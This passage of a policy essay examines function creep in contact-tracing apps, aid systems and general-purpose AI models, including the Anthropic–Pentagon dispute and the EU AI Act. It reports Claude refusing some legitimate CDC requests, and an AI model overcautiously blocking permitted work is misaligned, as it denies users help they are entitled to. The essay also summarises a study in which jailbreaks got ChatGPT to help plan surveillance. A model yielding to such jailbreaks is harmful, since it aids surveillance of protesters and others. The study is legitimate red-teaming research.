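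Singapore had deleted the rest of its tracing data by 1 February 2024, but police will keep the data from the murder case indefinitely because someone may challenge the conviction or sentence (MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024). The data presumably came from someone other than the suspect. Keeping it is reasonable, since a defendant may need the evidence, but one police request still created an exception to the promise of deletion.

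Users also had some control. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) states that when someone left the programme, their phone and identity numbers were deleted within three to five working days. Nobody could then decode the traces they had left on other people's phones, but the government kept any contact logs they had already uploaded.

Under Singapore's law, a minister had to declare the emergency over and officials had to delete the data. DP-3T's designers wanted the system to dismantle itself. Phones and the server would erase data after 14 days, and once people stopped reporting infections, the server would have nothing left to distribute.

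### What narrow design costs

Health officials learn less from a decentralised app. With TraceTogether, they knew whom to call, but with DP-3T they learned that someone was at risk only if that person got in touch after an alert. Apple and Google's system gave them a little more information after an alert, such as the day and length of the contact, but not who had met whom.

Troncoso and colleagues accept that proximity data could be valuable to epidemiologists but say they did not design their system to provide it. They argue, without estimating the loss, that researchers would lose less than it seems, because such data can't show who infected whom or capture infection through surfaces or lingering air. As a compromise, Singapore's law let researchers use data that no longer identified anyone.

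The Singapore government said that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average time needed to trace contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. That is a large gain in an epidemic, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of TraceTogether from that of the other tools, or show how much smaller the gain would have been with a decentralised app.

A more private design could find more contacts if many more people trusted it enough to join, even if officials learned less about each contact. An app records a contact only if both people use it, so the share of contacts it detects grows roughly with the square of the share of people using it. If 40% of people take part, it can detect about 16% of contacts, and if 80% do, about 64%. A centralised system can also reach many people. In Singapore, more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token by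 February 2021, a month after the minister's admission, though this figure includes people who had stopped using them.

Decentralised apps also gave Apple and Google a say in public health policy. The companies decided which authorities could use their system, what data the apps could collect and when to switch the system off in each region. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2022) complain that Switzerland's app measured distance and duration imprecisely, and that the Swiss adapted their law to the companies' constraints. A limit built into phones is harder for a government to remove than a legal one, even when the government has a good reason to remove it.

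Swissinfo points out that the card's main drawback for aid agencies is that it can't show whether someone has registered twice, which UNHCR's central register can. The ICRC's policy gives no estimate of how many duplicate claims the card lets through. An agency could estimate this by visiting a sample of recipients at home, then compare the value of the extra claims with the cost and risk of running a central database.

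Researchers are trying to make that choice unnecessary. Biometric Update's *Decentralized biometric system proposed for privacy in ICRC aid distribution* describes a card-based system that they developed with the ICRC. It checks whether a card is genuine, what aid its holder is entitled to and whether a household is trying to collect the same aid twice. One of the researchers, Wouter Lueks, who also worked on DP-3T, said a forthcoming paper would propose a way to detect duplicate enrolments without storing everyone's biometrics in one place. Even that might not remove all the risk, because a soldier could use the same check to find out whether someone is registered.

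## What changes with general-purpose AI models

The ICRC's reader for aid cards does only one job. By contrast, a single general-purpose model, such as one of the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can translate a plea for help, summarise a medical report, write software or sort a million messages by the senders' politics. These models have no single original purpose, so it is harder to say when function creep has begun.

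Aid workers already use general-purpose AI models without waiting for a humanitarian version. In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a community aid network. Of these, 49 said they used generative AI in that work. The survey spread through personal contacts, so the share among the network's 26,000 or more responders could be quite different.

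Koops's idea of a "proper activity" still works if it applies to each deployment and not to the model. Suppose a suicide helpline instructs a model to read incoming messages and put people in immediate danger first. Someone could change that instruction to pick out anyone who mentions an expired visa, without changing the model or the messages it reads. Delhi's police had to assemble a new gallery, and ICE signed contracts that left some record of its reasons. At the helpline, the only trace might be an edited sentence in a file that outsiders never see. Purpose limitation would still cover the texters' personal data, but a breach would be much harder to notice.

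### Who can see the new use

A supplier's power to stop a new use depends on where the model runs. If customers use the model through the supplier's service, every request passes through the supplier's computers. If the supplier publishes the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Government customers may have a third arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security work.

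| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own service | Requests and answers, if it logs them | A single request or a whole account |
| Partner platforms for national security users (Claude Gov) | No direct view of how the military uses it | Nothing by technical means; it has only its contract |
| The customer's computers, using published weights | Nothing | Nothing |

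OpenAI used the first kind of control in February 2025, when it banned accounts that it linked to China. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that the users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The ban cut off further help, but the users kept the code they already had. The New York Times reported at the time that OpenAI's investigators thought the tool itself ran on Llama, a Meta model. Llama's weights are public, so neither company could switch it off.

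Logging also creates risks for people with good reasons for secrecy. Some of the Sudanese volunteers feared that typing in details of the people they help could endanger those people. A supplier's log of such requests is another record that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. An aid agency that runs a model with published weights on its own computers avoids that risk but gives up the supplier's supervision.

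### How far ChatGPT helps to build surveillance systems

Hussain tested whether ChatGPT would help people build or plan surveillance, using 110 requests in seven groups, including camera networks, profiling of individuals and disinformation. Half the requests stated the task plainly, and the rest were jailbreaks, which use a fictional setting, a claim of authority or a similar device to get round a model's refusals. Hussain sent all the requests to ChatGPT's free public website between March and May 2026, logged out and in a new session each time, and read every answer.

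ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 73 of 110 overall. The two sets described different scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show how much jailbreaking helps. The retries are better evidence of that. Of the 22 plain requests that failed, 8 succeeded when Hussain put a standard jailbreak text in front of them, though a few might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway because a model's answers vary.

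These figures don't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance requests in general. Hussain revised the requests during a pilot, kept jailbreak techniques that had worked, and says the set is not representative. One person did the main scoring, and OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model answered. The study did not compare the answers with what a web search would find. Hussain concedes that much of the material is probably scattered across other sources, but argues that the danger lies in having it gathered and adapted in one conversation.

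ChatGPT helped least with requests about disinformation and censorship (8 of 18) and most with those that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12). It also helped with 12 of the 15 requests about infrastructure, many of which read like ordinary engineering questions. A request to design a system that looks for faces on many cameras could come from a police force searching for lost children, as Delhi's police did at first, or from one searching for protesters. The wording need not reveal the purpose, so a policy of answering or refusing such requests would affect both forces alike.

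### Six systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems that governments and police had already used or piloted, across ten stages from the first idea to current use. The systems were Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, police face recognition vans in Britain, an Amsterdam welfare fraud model called SlimmeCheck, the Israeli army's targeting system Lavender, a policing platform in Xinjiang, China, and the Moscow metro's face recognition system, Sfera. Working from public documents, mostly in July and August 2025, they looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, such as punishing dissent or escaping oversight.

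They found such features in democracies as well as autocracies. The main ones were heavy reliance on automated decisions, the merging of many databases, police use of administrative records, gaps in regulation, users who ignore the rules, and data that identify protected groups. Sfera is the clearest case of function creep among the six. The authorities introduced it as a quicker way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

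Six hand-picked systems can't establish how common these features are. Sania and colleagues also left the features that restrain misuse for later research, so their study doesn't show whether a similar system with better safeguards would have turned out differently. None of the six is a general-purpose model. But they conclude that authoritarian uses do not require highly capable AI, which suggests watching what agencies connect a model to at least as closely as how capable it is. ICE already uses commercial language models to extract addresses from warrants for ELITE, its map of deportation targets.

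### OpenAI and military use

For most general-purpose models, the closest thing to a stated purpose is the usage policy, the supplier's rules on what customers may do with the model. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company replaced it with a version that no longer mentioned the military but still prohibited harming people and developing or using weapons. OpenAI said the revision made the policy clearer. The Intercept, an American news site, reported the deletion on 12 January.

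At Davos the following week, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave two examples of what the old ban had seemed to rule out: cybersecurity tools, which OpenAI was developing with the Pentagon's research agency, and ways to prevent suicide among veterans. Few people would oppose either. OpenAI's later defence work went considerably further:

- In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.
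- In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's announcement emphasised health care for service members and cyber defence, while the Pentagon's said the work covered "warfighting".
- In February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified military systems.

The first step fits Koops's definition fairly well, because OpenAI presented a change in kind as a tidier version of the same policy. It announced the later steps openly, and shooting down drones that are attacking soldiers is easy to defend. But the examples from January 2024 gave little idea of where the change would lead within 25 months. OpenAI could have made specific exceptions for cybersecurity and suicide prevention and kept the rest of the ban.

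According to Hussain, the 2026 agreement bans mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting. It also requires the models to run only in the cloud, which should leave OpenAI more control than handing over the weights would. But the extract that OpenAI published also allowed the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", so how much the bans restrict depends largely on how the two sides interpret them, and outsiders can't check how they apply them.

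### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a harder time keeping its usage policy intact, because a powerful customer, the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War), wanted part of it removed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under looser rules than the public's, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

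On 24 February, according to the court, Hegseth threatened to use a wartime production law to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

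The government's best argument is that it, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use AI. Elected leaders answer to voters and courts for what the armed forces do, and a software company does not. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. The Pentagon also denied wanting the prohibited uses. The radio station WFMD reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The government added in court that it could not trust a company so publicly critical of its views to protect the integrity of the company's models.

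Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. If so, "all lawful uses" would permit uses that legislators never considered, much as Swedish law did when phone records became more revealing. Amodei also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

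The two courts that have ruled disagree. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She found that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked but had no reasonable basis for calling Anthropic a saboteur. The government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after the military installed it. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was likely to appeal.

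On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the statute allows the government to blacklist.

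Both rulings can stand because the designations are separate actions under different statutes, as the government argued (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). That doesn't resolve the constitutional disagreement. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

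Anthropic kept its two limits, but it could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. A usage policy of this kind mainly governs what a supplier agrees to sell, and a customer who dislikes it can buy from someone else. The appeals ruling, if it stands, may also discourage other suppliers from setting such limits. Anthropic says the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

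### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts limits on use into law, where a supplier can't rewrite them. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
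- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Delhi's police bought facial recognition software to find missing children, which is among the first of three purposes for which the EU AI Act lets police use live facial recognition in public. Cameras installed for that purpose can also be used for the other two, so the Act relies on controlling each search. Police may look only for specific people, within limits of time and place, and need approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency they can start first but must apply within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. These rules would prevent police from scanning a protest for anyone with a criminal record, but searches of recorded footage fall under separate, weaker rules.

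The Act also places a provider's legal duties on anyone who repurposes an AI system that is not classed as high-risk, including a general-purpose one, for a high-risk use. Suppose a charity's chatbot explains asylum forms, and a government adapts it to assess whether applicants are telling the truth. The government would then have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs and arrange human oversight. This is a good answer to the problem of the edited instruction because the duty follows the new use even if the software stays the same, but it still depends on the new user admitting that the purpose has changed.

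Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the national governments provisionally agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, migration and welfare. The delay covers the rule on changes of purpose but not the ban on live face recognition.

A larger gap is the Act's exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the preamble, the exemption applies even to a system first sold for civilian use. If an army takes over a rescue agency's software, the Act therefore does not cover the army's use, even though the purpose has changed greatly. According to Hussain, another gap is that the Act regulates the surveillance systems people deploy but may not cover a chatbot's advice on how to build them.

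### Proposals for controlling new uses

When permission to use a system expires, somebody has to decide whether the use should continue. Singapore's contact-tracing law required the government to delete the data after the pandemic, and it deleted almost all of it. ICE's licences for Clearview expired, but the agency bought new ones for a wider stated purpose. An expiry date is therefore a much stronger safeguard if someone other than the organisation using the system decides on renewal.

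Requiring fresh approval for each new use would have forced Delhi's police to ask before they scanned a political rally. This requirement need not block good uses, since an approving body could have quickly allowed Ukraine's search for abducted children. Eurodac is the main evidence against relying on approval alone, because legislators approved every extension. Nobody can approve every request to a general-purpose model, so the rule needs to define what counts as a new use. A sensible definition would be any change in whose data the model reads, who receives the results or what can happen to the people it picks out.

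Public logs work best when they record something users can't easily disguise, such as the number of police searches in Eurodac's yearly statistics. Flock requires officers to enter a reason for each search, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found the reasons were often too vague to audit. An agency using a language model could publish the model's standing instructions and every change to them. This would expose the helpline's switch from suicide to visas without revealing anyone's messages, although police would object that suspects could learn what to avoid.

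The best evidence for outside audits comes from Amsterdam, which dropped SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits. Officials could point to test results showing that the system performed worse than the existing process. Sania and colleagues recommend setting such standards before a pilot, so that officials can withdraw a system without losing face. But the Amsterdam audits tested whether the system was fair and accurate, and a system can be both while serving a purpose nobody approved. Auditors also need the power to stop a use. The EDPS had that power over the EU's asylum agency, but Frontex's rights officer lacks it. Longo warns that audit trails may show control only on paper.

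Technical limits have worked well where designers left out the data that another use would need, as Apple and Google did. Limits inside a general-purpose model are weaker, as Hussain's jailbreaks show, and they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix this. Limiting what the model can reach is probably more effective. A chatbot with no connection to a refugee register can't search it, even if a user tells it to.

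Deletion on exit means that a supplier or partner must erase the data when an arrangement ends. Deletion is hard to verify, as ICE found with its stray copies of Medicaid data, and impossible to enforce against a government such as Myanmar's. An aid agency that lets a supplier train a model on its case files should require the supplier to delete that model too. Crisis Text Line's announcement about Loris did not address this.
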